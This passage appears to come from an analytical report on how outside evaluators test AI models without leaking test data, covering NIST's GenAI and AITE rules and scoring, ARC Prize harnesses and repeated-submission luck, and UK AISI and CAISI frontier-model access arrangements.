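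Only models from US companies or institutions may take part, and fine-tuned versions of other models don't qualify. NIST cites "security and compliance reasons" without giving details. TrojAI offers one reason for caution, since Reese and colleagues found that people can plant trojans in almost any kind of model and that detection gets harder as models grow. But developers in any country can plant a trojan, and a model in a container without network access can do little harm beyond giving bad answers. The rule also narrows what the results will cover by excluding, for example, an American team's fine-tuned version of a Chinese Qwen model.

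Most of these restrictions came with the February revision. In the first version of the plan, NIST (2025) already asked for a container with a read-only input folder but did not ban network access, require fixed sampling or exclude foreign models. The form on which generator teams describe their systems still has a place for external services such as Wikipedia and news feeds, which a container without network access cannot reach.

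### The exception for commercial models

Many teams build on commercial models whose weights they don't have, so they can't put those models in a container image. NIST lets approved systems call such models over a restricted connection if the systems look up documents before answering or combine several model calls in a workflow. A team can't just forward the questions to an unmodified model. NIST will publish a fixed list of allowed providers and models. Its examples include OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Gemini on Google's cloud.

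NIST supplies the login credentials when the container starts, and the system may not store or export them. This does more than protect NIST's account. A team that used its own account might be able to read the test questions in the usage records. With NIST's account, the team should get nothing back even if its container sends the entire test set to the provider. (The protection is weaker if the provider enters the challenge itself, and registration is open to any organisation that accepts the rules.)

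The exception weakens the secrecy of the test set because some of the test text reaches outside companies' servers, as in any test run through an API. NIST's plan has rules on which services a container may contact and how it must handle the credentials, but none on whether the providers may log, keep or train on the text. NIST describes the permitted connections as "internal", which may mean that the traffic passes through NIST's own gateway, but the text would still have to reach the commercial model. NIST may well have a contract that forbids retention, but participants can't tell from the plan.

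NIST will probably have to expose some test material to model providers even if no team uses the exception, because it also intends to run unmodified GPT, Claude and Gemini models as baselines and presumably doesn't have their weights.

The damage would be smaller than from a leaked mathematics test. The generator test has no answer key, because a generator's score depends on whether discriminators can tell its narratives from human ones. But if NIST reused the topics and prompts, a provider that had trained its next model on them would have an advantage.

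The model is also no longer sealed. A provider can update the model behind an API without changing the hash of the team's container, so two runs of that container could measure different systems.

### What NIST can learn about a submission

The rules restrict the developer much more than they restrict NIST, which has the whole system in a form it can run. As in the face test, NIST's staff could copy the software they run. Here they could also read any uncompiled code and try the system on their own inputs.

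TrojAI was partly meant to let NIST experiment with the detectors that teams submitted. From the ninth round, NIST required each team to put its detector's adjustable settings in a separate file, describe the technique and identify the version of the code. The container also had to include a mode in which NIST could retrain the detector on other models. NIST's *License* allows staff to use submitted containers for internal, unpublished experiments, whereas the face recognition agreement limits NIST to the agreed test and corrective reruns. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators varied the detectors' settings to see how sensitive the results were, and found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team.

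Research teams working under contract had little reason to object to any of this, but a company with a valuable commercial model would have more. Teams in the GenAI challenge will sign an agreement when they register, and its terms on what NIST may do with a container image will matter at least as much as the network settings.

### The cost of repeatable answers

NIST requires GenAI teams to fix the temperature and all other sampling settings, and to make identical inputs produce identical outputs "if applicable". A team then can't benefit from one lucky run, and NIST can check a disputed score by running the image again.

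Teams can comply and still let the model sample from many possible words if they start the random number generator from the same seed each time, so that every run gives the same output. The simpler method is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token. That tends to make the writing flatter and more repetitive, which is a disadvantage in a contest to sound human. With either method, NIST sees only one of the several answers a customer would get by repeating the prompt. The choice of setting can also change a score substantially, as it did in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with contaminated models.

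Fixed settings may still not give identical text. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order on different runs, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the text that follows. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the model somewhat. Neither NIST nor a participating team can force one on a commercial provider's servers, so the rule is hard to reconcile with the exception for outside models. The words "if applicable" may be there for that reason.

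### Models that need many machines

TrojAI gave each container one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, according to NIST. The largest models the detectors had to examine had 9 billion weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision, so holding it in memory would take fifty of those processors.

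In its first GenAI plan, NIST gave 8 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory as examples of limits it might impose. In the February version, NIST sets no limit and asks each team to report what its system needs. More hardware would solve only part of the problem. When a model runs across several machines, they have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and NIST's standard command cuts the container off from all other machines. NIST could connect a group of machines only to each other, but it would then have to run a cluster set up for one developer's model without the engineers who normally maintain such a system. Under the current GenAI rules, the largest commercial models can realistically take part only through the API exception.

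## NIST's AI Technology Evaluation of 2026

NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on July 27, 2026. Data providers give NIST a private dataset and a task to perform on it, model providers submit AI models, and NIST tests the models on the data. In the face, TrojAI and GenAI tests, outsiders also submit software, but NIST or a sponsor chooses the task.

A data provider, such as a laboratory with thousands of labelled images that it can't publish, finds out how well leading models do its own kind of work without having to build a testing system. A model provider finds out how its model compares with others on the same data, scored in the same way. Anyone who accepts the programme's rules may ask to take part in either role.

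The arrangement also requires trust in the data providers, who presumably keep copies of their datasets and could leak them or train on them. A company that supplied a dataset and then entered a model would be tested on its own data. NIST asks for data that is "inaccessible to others", but its public documents contain no rule against doing both. The agreement that participants sign may contain one.

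### The queue and the four phases

AITE is meant to run indefinitely. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to start with a very limited number of additional tests and models, mainly to practise working with outsiders. It then plans to take a small number to widen the range of tasks, followed by a large number to scale up. The fourth phase is open-ended growth. NIST gives no dates for the phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many people want to take part. The finished service would be fully automated and have hundreds of tests.

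NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so well-known companies will get no priority. In the early phases, it will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much good they are likely to do. This probably favours tasks with short answers that a program can mark, and all three opening tests are of this kind.

NIST promises a summary report at least once a year and a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with a measure of uncertainty. Elsewhere it commits to posting the results of every submitted system, but the road map refers to each "eligible" model without defining the term. If NIST can declare a model ineligible after testing it, readers may not see every result.

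### The three opening tests

The first tests are for vision language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. NIST gives each model the images with a prompt and compares the model's answers with labels that the developer never receives.

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap single electrons, and may be useful in quantum computers. Researchers have to tune its voltages, largely by trial and error. They record how the device responds in an image called a charge stability diagram. In the quantum dot test, NIST (2026) shows the model small patches of these diagrams, 641 in all, and asks for the probabilities that a patch shows no dot, one dot or two. The metric is the mean squared error:

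$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(p_{ij}-y_{ij})^2$$

Here *n* is the number of images, *p* is the model's probability for each state and *y* is the probability in the label. Suppose the label assigns a probability of 1 to one dot, (0, 1, 0), and the model outputs (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, and their average is 0.047. A perfect model scores 0. An algorithm based on the physics of the device produced the labels, and four experts separately reviewed the labelled diagrams.

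The genome test concerns variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference human genome. Software finds them by lining up fragments of the person's DNA against the reference, and it makes mistakes. For each of 10,000 trials, NIST (2026) gives the model an image of a small region and a list of the variants supposedly in it. The model has to decide whether the whole list is correct. Accepting a faulty list counts as a miss, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm. The score is the average of the two error rates:

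$$\text{Average error rate} = \frac{P_{\text{miss}} + P_{\text{false alarm}}}{2}$$

A model that accepts every list has a miss rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0, so it scores 0.5 no matter how many lists are faulty.

In the public safety test, NIST (2026) shows the model three frames from a video and asks whether they contain evidence of a public safety event. The 3,000 sets of frames come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. Human annotators watched the videos and supplied the labels. The metric is a detection cost function, which assigns a weight to each kind of error.

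### Working out the detection cost

The raw cost is

$$C = C_{\text{miss}}\,P_{\text{event}}\,P_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}\,(1-P_{\text{event}})\,P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

NIST sets the cost of a miss at 1, the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the probability of an event at 1%. The last figure is an assumption about how often events happen in use, and need not match the share of events in the test. NIST then divides the raw cost by that of the cheapest system that ignores the images. Such a system never raises an alarm and costs 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. After the division, the score simplifies to

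$$C_{\text{norm}} = P_{\text{miss}} + 1980 \times P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

because 20 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 1,980.

Suppose 200 of the 3,000 sets show an event, and a model misses 20 of them and raises one false alarm on the other 2,800. Its miss rate is 0.1 and its false alarm rate is about 0.00036, so it scores 0.1 + 0.71 = 0.81. A second false alarm would raise its score to 1.51. A system that never raised an alarm would miss every event but score 1, which is better than 1.51.

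Surprisingly, NIST sets the cost of a false alarm at twenty times that of a miss. It describes a false alarm as wasting a dispatcher's time, but introduces the test by pointing out that a slow response to an emergency can lead to deaths. NIST may want to protect dispatchers who watch many cameras from too many useless alerts, but the 1% figure already accounts for how rare events are. NIST may instead have reversed the two costs by mistake. The wording is weak evidence of this, because NIST follows the costs with "However" and the observation that events are rare, which would make more sense if a miss had the higher cost. If the costs were swapped, the multiplier would be 4.95 instead of 1,980, and the model with one false alarm would score 0.102.

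The choice also affects how a developer should prepare. A model tuned to raise an alarm only when nearly certain will do well under the published costs but could do badly if they were reversed. NIST gives every model the same fixed prompt but does not include it in the test plan, so it is unclear whether the prompt mentions the costs.

### One example model's results

According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the evaluation period was due to begin in August 2026. In the middle of that month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry, "Example Model 1", with a submission date of May 1. NIST describes it only as an open-source model released in the fall of 2025. No results from outside participants appear to have followed by the fall of 2026.

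| Test | Trials | Metric (lower is better) | Score for a fixed answer | Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | At most 0.222, for one third on each state | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5, for always accepting or always rejecting | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost | 1, for never raising an alarm | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

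The model did worse than a fixed answer on both scientific tests. On quantum dots, it may still have recognised something. If the labels are close to certain, a model that always puts full confidence in one state and is right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27. Squared error penalises overconfidence, as cross-entropy did in TrojAI, but much less severely.

The genome score is harder to explain. Guessing at random gives about 0.5, and the whole interval lies above that, so the model was wrong more often than chance would explain. Reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 0.44. The model may have made consistent errors in the difficult regions. It may also have given replies other than the two permitted answers, and NIST does not explain how it marks those.

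The model seems to have done extremely well on public safety events, perhaps implausibly well given that it did worse than a fixed answer on the other two tests. Under the printed costs, a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score, because at most 3,000 sets can be free of events. The model could therefore score 0.0688 only by raising no false alarms and missing about 7% of events. If NIST swapped the two costs when scoring, the same score would allow false alarms on up to 1.4% of the sets without an event. NIST could settle which happened by publishing the miss and false alarm rates separately, without revealing any images.

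The interval for this test is also questionable. NIST computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which normally means redrawing the trials at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score many times. If the model made no false alarms, none can appear in the resamples. But a model that raised a false alarm on one eventless set in 3,000 would have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing the test without a false alarm. Under the printed costs, that model's expected score would be 0.66 higher, so the upper limit of 0.104 is far too low.

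NIST says it created or collected the data for all three tests in April 2026. The model was released in the fall of 2025, so it could not have trained on the test images. It may still have trained on some of the facts behind them, because NIST does not identify the genomes in the test or state whether their sequences are already public.

### Protection by rule

NIST will treat and protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to its *FAQs*. CUI is a US government category for information that is sensitive but not secret. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that the government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.

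The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) sets a common policy on CUI for the whole executive branch. Agencies must minimise the risk of unauthorised disclosure "while allowing timely access by authorized holders" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Safeguarding*, 2021). Authorised holders may keep the information in any space they judge to have adequate physical or procedural controls. Computer systems that handle ordinary CUI must meet at least the government's "moderate" standard for confidentiality, and agencies must use approved methods to destroy the information (copy of the rule at CustomsMobile).

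This is better than a vague promise of care, since the duties are written down and apply to other agencies as well. They cover who may open a file and how they must look after it. An authorised NIST employee can still read the weights, and although copying them would break a rule, no technical barrier such as an enclave prevents it. Data providers are in the same position, because NIST's staff need access to the images and labels to run and check the tests.

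NIST is also not entirely clear about its progress. In the *FAQs* it promises CUI protection for all submissions, but in the road map it lists security sufficient for CUI data among the aims of the finished programme. The two statements may be compatible if the road map refers to sensitive operational data from government agencies, which may need more protection than NIST can offer at first. Companies would do well to ask NIST what protection is in place before they submit anything.

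### What remains unpublished

Any model that can "adhere to the API" may enter, but NIST's public pages for the programme do not include the API. The term could mean a list of functions for NIST's program to call, as in the face test, or a connection to the developer's servers. NIST describes submitting models to a "sequestered testbed environment", which suggests that it will run them itself, probably in something like the GenAI containers. That wording does not rule out a model served remotely, though, and NIST has provided for such access in ARIA, a programme on the risks and impacts of AI. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* covers the transfer of "access credentials" as well as software.

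NIST assures participants that no model will train on the evaluation data. It can keep that promise on its own only if it runs the models offline, which matters particularly to data providers.

The AITE Participation Agreement is also missing from the public pages, so outsiders can't compare its terms with those of the face and speaker agreements. NIST hasn't announced a limit on how often a developer may resubmit a model, such as the four-month wait in the face test. The queue will slow resubmissions while capacity is short, but full automation would remove much of the delay.

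NIST has not said when it will delete submitted models. It tells model providers that they will see results on "an increasing number of datasets and tasks", so either NIST will keep the models for future tests or providers will have to resubmit them. Keeping them would have a scientific advantage, because a model sealed in 2026 can't have trained on a dataset created in 2028. But it would also leave developers' weights on government machines for years.

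### How far the scores reach

NIST's documents describe AITE as a set of performance tests, but some early coverage overstated what the programme measures. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* calls it a vehicle for "AI model safety analysis". A good score for spotting emergencies on video is not evidence that a model is safe to release. Another part of NIST works on that question. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on one of its tests, which examines how models handle chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends.

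NIST warns in the *FAQs* that, with so few datasets and tasks, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new ones. Even with many more, it expects only that "some generalization of results might be possible in some circumstances". In an earlier draft on measuring AI, NIST doubted that a single meaningful evaluation was possible, because AI has so many applications and people might want to measure so many properties.

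*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) summarises NIST guidance from February 2026 that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, an estimate of its performance on a wider population of similar questions. AITE's intervals can help with estimating generalised accuracy only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Even then, the intervals may be too narrow if many trials come from the same video or diagram and NIST resamples them as though they were unrelated.

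The test plans also contain specific reasons for caution. NIST took its genome images from difficult regions, so a model's error rate there is likely to be higher than across the whole genome. The public safety videos are scripted, and real emergencies may look different. In the sets that show an event, the three frames come from its start, middle and end, so somebody had already found the event in the video, which a system watching live cameras would have to do itself.

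## The ARC Prize: offline entries, commercial models and repeated attempts

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, tests AI systems in two ways on the same benchmarks. In its yearly competition, entrants hand over their code and weights, which run on machines with no internet connection. Commercial developers keep their weights, and the foundation sends them the questions through an API.

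The foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system gets two guesses at each test grid, and one of them must be exactly right. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, which the player starts without being told the controls or the goal.

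*Navigating ARC-AGI*, an unofficial guide for entrants, gives the sizes of the ARC-AGI-2 sets, and the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the set sizes for the newer benchmark.

| Set | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | ARC-AGI-3 games | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | About 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 25 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | 55 | Developers' servers, during API tests |
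| Fully private | 120 | 55 | A few trusted partners |

The hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2 resemble the public ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit that by having a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched digits to colours correctly, although the prompt had neither given the colour code nor mentioned ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that hidden tasks had leaked, because the public tasks use the same code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation built the hidden games largely around mechanics that the public games lack.

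### Entries that run offline

The competition takes place on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning contests. An entrant submits a notebook, a document containing code that Kaggle can execute. As ARC Prize explains in its starter kit, Kaggle first runs the notebook to check that it works. When the entrant decides to use up a submission, Kaggle runs the notebook again on the hidden games and posts a score. The internet is off, so entrants have to supply the weights of any model they use and can't call GPT or Claude. (Google's Gemini is among the models the foundation tests, so Google's rivals have some reason to care how well Kaggle keeps the hidden games from the rest of the company.)

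Entrants give up far more than developers do at NIST. According to ARC Prize, they must publish their own code and methods, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, before they receive official scores on the private set. This rule suits academics and hobbyists, but a company that sells access to its model would be giving away its product.

Because the entries run on cheap hardware, their scores are also very weak evidence of how a leading commercial model would do on the same tasks. For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize valued the computing power on offer at about $50. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, with a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private set. The winning team, from Nvidia, used a model with only 4 billion weights.

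In 2025 the live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize released scores on the private tasks only once, after the contest closed. Teams could tune their entries to the semi-private tasks but had no feedback from the private ones. A pre-launch version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* described the same arrangement for 2026, but the official page that replaced it does not mention the arrangement.

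### Commercial models and the semi-private set

ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every company whose model it tests over an API. It also leaves web search off, because a model that searched for help could put the questions on the web. It still expects some leakage over time, so it calls the test set semi-private. Government institutes that test models over APIs have to accept a similar risk.

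*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run verified tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required data retention. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Its verified leaderboard therefore lacked one of the strongest models. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic eased the policy so that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. That may be enough for the foundation.

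ARC Prize also monitors the gap between models' scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over time, developers may have obtained the semi-private tasks or fitted their models to them. This check depends on knowing how large the gap should be, but ARC Prize describes the public games in ARC-AGI-3 as harder than the semi-private ones in its testing policy and as easier in its paper. The paper is probably right, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which excludes them.

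### One model, two harnesses

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level, the foundation computes

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the number a typical human tester took. A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level has to stop. A model that forgets what it has learned about a game will repeat its experiments and lose marks quickly, so the harness matters a great deal.

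The foundation at first wanted to test models with as little harness as possible. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it promised to give every model the same short prompt and no tools, arguing that a truly general AI wouldn't need help built for the task. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public games. On another game, it had scored 0% with or without the harness.

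In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped the model in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can repeat the experiment on the public games.

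When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features kept the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the foundation can't read, and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each of six reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

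| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different settings. At the same setting, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points. Astra scored far higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning off than on the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

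On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. If September's Standard harness worked like the one OpenAI criticised in July, it kept the model's visible replies from turn to turn but deleted its private reasoning. This may explain the result, because a model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, while a model with a little private reasoning may do its useful thinking there and lose it.

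The gap between the harnesses is also mild evidence against a leak, because a model that had memorised the semi-private games should have done well with either harness. Only a run on the fully private games could settle whether there was a leak, and the foundation would need Astra's weights to do that without exposing those games too.

People soon compared scores from different harnesses, widely sharing Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the minimal harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published this comparison itself, and says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

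It is tempting to call the Standard score the model's real ability and the rest scaffolding. But customers can use the features in the Provider Adapter, and the Standard harness is also a piece of software with its own effects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would rule out harnesses that somebody made for the benchmark but allow general settings that every API customer can use, provided the tester reports the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores. (Its testing policy also caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that at retail prices, and the most expensive came to $49,791.)

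A sealed submission therefore has to include the weights, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting, and rules for what the model remembers from turn to turn and what happens when its context fills up. It also has to set limits on time, tokens and actions. If compaction relies on a second model or on software at the developer's end, that has to go into the container too, or the institute will be testing a weaker system than the one on sale. The hash should cover all of this. If the institute also wants to compare developers, it can rerun the same weights in its own harness, as the foundation does, and label each score with the harness used.

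### Picking the best of many attempts

A developer can raise its score on a hidden test by trying often enough, even if it never changes the harness or sees a question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test unreleased variants in private and publish only the result they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

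Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site's operators disputed some of their conclusions. The statistical problem does not depend on who was right about the details. Suppose a hidden test has 120 right-or-wrong tasks, as many as ARC-AGI-2's private set, and a model would get half of all such tasks right in the long run. Its score on these particular 120 tasks depends partly on luck, with a standard error of

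$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{120}} = 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. Now suppose a developer enters 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 50% and with errors independent of the others'. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The developer can therefore expect its best variant to score about 59%, although none of the variants is better than the rest. With 10,000 tasks the standard error is 0.5 points, and the best variant gains only about 1 point.

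Assuming independent errors is too pessimistic for variants of a single model, which tend to fail on the same tasks. A test that happens to suit one variant suits them all, and this shared luck doesn't help the developer choose between them. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Tasks | Standard error | Gain from best of 27, independent errors | Gain if correlation is 0.5 | Gain if correlation is 0.8 |
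|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4.6 points | 9.1 points | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A developer would gain nothing by testing twenty-seven identical copies that always give the same answers. Real variants also differ in ability, so a developer who picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model. But readers who see one score can't tell how much of it is luck unless they know how many variants the developer tried.

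The foundation's rules do not fully prevent this. ARC Prize reports a single run and discourages companies from using its tests for development. It also promises to publish results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, but the policy sets no deadline for a variant that the developer never releases.

### Learning from the scores

A developer who uses each score to decide what to submit next can gain more than luck alone would give, as Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder*. For example, a developer could submit 27 sets of random answers to a test of 120 yes-or-no questions, then reverse every answer in each set that scored below 50%, so that all 27 sets score at least 50%. The developer could then make one more submission that answers each question by majority vote among the 27 sets. Its expected score is about 65%, even though the developer has never read a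 question and would average 50% on a fresh test.

The trick works because each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and the vote combines this information. On 10,000 questions, the same 27 submissions would bring the vote to only about 52% accuracy. The trick also needs questions that a guess can often get right, and nobody will match an ARC grid by guessing at random. But the gradual tuning that NIST tries to slow in its face test is a milder version of the trick, and honest teams probably do it without meaning to.

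### Limits, coarser scores and new tasks

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer submissions. NIST's face test allows one every four months, so 27 attempts take almost nine years, compared with at most four weeks on Kaggle, where entrants get at least one submission a day. A limit has to be strict to help much, because the best of three independent variants still gains an average of 3.9 points on 120 tasks, over 40% of the gain from 27. But under strict limits, honest developers may wait months to correct a small mistake, and a dishonest one can get round the limits by entering under several names.

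An institute can also return less information with each score. In Blum and Hardt's Ladder method, the evaluator chooses a step, say 5 points, and records each entrant's best reported score. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the evaluator reports the new result, rounded to the nearest multiple of 5. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A team on 50% that submits something scoring 53% sees 50% again, and can't tell whether the change helped a little or did harm. Hiding these small differences spoils the voting trick, which relies on them.

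The Ladder doesn't remove luck from a small test. If the first of the 27 equally good variants scored 50% on 120 tasks, at least one of the rest would almost certainly beat it by more than 5 points, and the evaluator would report the lucky result. A larger step would block most such flukes, but it would also hide real improvements that took months of work. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a well-chosen step, the error in the reported best score grows at most in proportion to

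$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *n* is the number of questions and *k* the number of submissions. The dependence on *k* is very weak, so an evaluator can allow many submissions if the test is large. With 27 submissions the expression comes to 0.11 for 10,000 questions, but to 0.41 for 120. This is a worst case and ignores constant factors, but a guarantee of roughly 41 points is no use to anyone. The foundation's method in 2025, with a second hidden set that it scored once at the end, suits small tests better. It costs twice as many tasks, and the final scores still have a standard error of several points.

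If the evaluator reports every attempt, or at least the number of attempts, readers can allow for luck when they interpret a score. This takes almost no effort, but developers dislike it because it puts their failures on record, and some would presumably decline to take part.

An evaluator eventually needs new tasks, and the foundation releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. For ARC-AGI-3, it set up a small game studio, had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. It paid testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. It tested about 500 people, so even one session each would have cost about $57,500, excluding bonuses and the studio's work. That is about the retail price of three Astra runs on the Provider Adapter.

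Scores on new tasks also can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. To compare a 2026 model with its predecessor on tasks written in 2027, the foundation has to run both, and it can test an older commercial model only while the developer keeps it available. An institute that holds a sealed snapshot of a model can run it on the new tasks at any time, if its agreement with the developer allows.

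## Frontier models: testing through the developer's servers and testing downloaded weights

An institute can rerun an old snapshot only if the developer once handed it over, which developers of leading commercial models rarely do. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test many of these frontier models, the most capable of their time. To test a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps, they depend on whatever access the developer grants. They can download open-weight models and run them themselves, as CAISI has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

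### What the UK institute asks for

UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. UK AISI set out what it wants from developers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025.

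The institute asks for both the version of each model that the developer intends to release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse harmful ones. If a tester asks the release version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. The institute also wants to be able to switch the developer's other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the institute chooses) through an API.

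That last request suggests that the weights stay with the developer. Bucknall and colleagues describe this arrangement as common for outside evaluators, who typically use the developer's API with a few privileges, such as a higher request limit. Every prompt and fine-tuning example then passes through the developer's machines, and the fine-tuning examples may reveal more about the institute's methods than the prompts do.

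UK AISI lists "non-logging guarantees" among the things evaluators need, but that doesn't mean it had them. It also wanted to agree with companies on how much to disclose, so that they could trust its results and fix the problems it found without learning its full method. It may have obtained better terms since.

Before the institute gets access to a model, it writes and approves its experiments, its scoring rules and a draft of the report. This stops testers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, but the developer may still be changing the model. Thorough testing can take several weeks, and developers don't always allow that long before a release. UK AISI was therefore considering doing most of its tests on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar to the one the public would get. It said that how similar they must be was an open scientific question. A hash wouldn't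 help, because it would show that the two versions differ but not by how much.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other parts of government may join the tests.

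The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a model tested on one would have to run inside it, which would keep the prompts off the developer's ordinary servers. CAISI wouldn't necessarily get the weights, because the developer or a cloud company could run the model there with security-cleared staff.

NIST does not state who runs the models or who can read the prompts. The government did not disclose the details of the agreements, according to the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain a no-logging clause. To offer much protection, such a clause would have to cover prompts flagged by the developer's automatic filters. Many developers run filters that flag requests about weapons or hacking, which are just the requests these institutes send.

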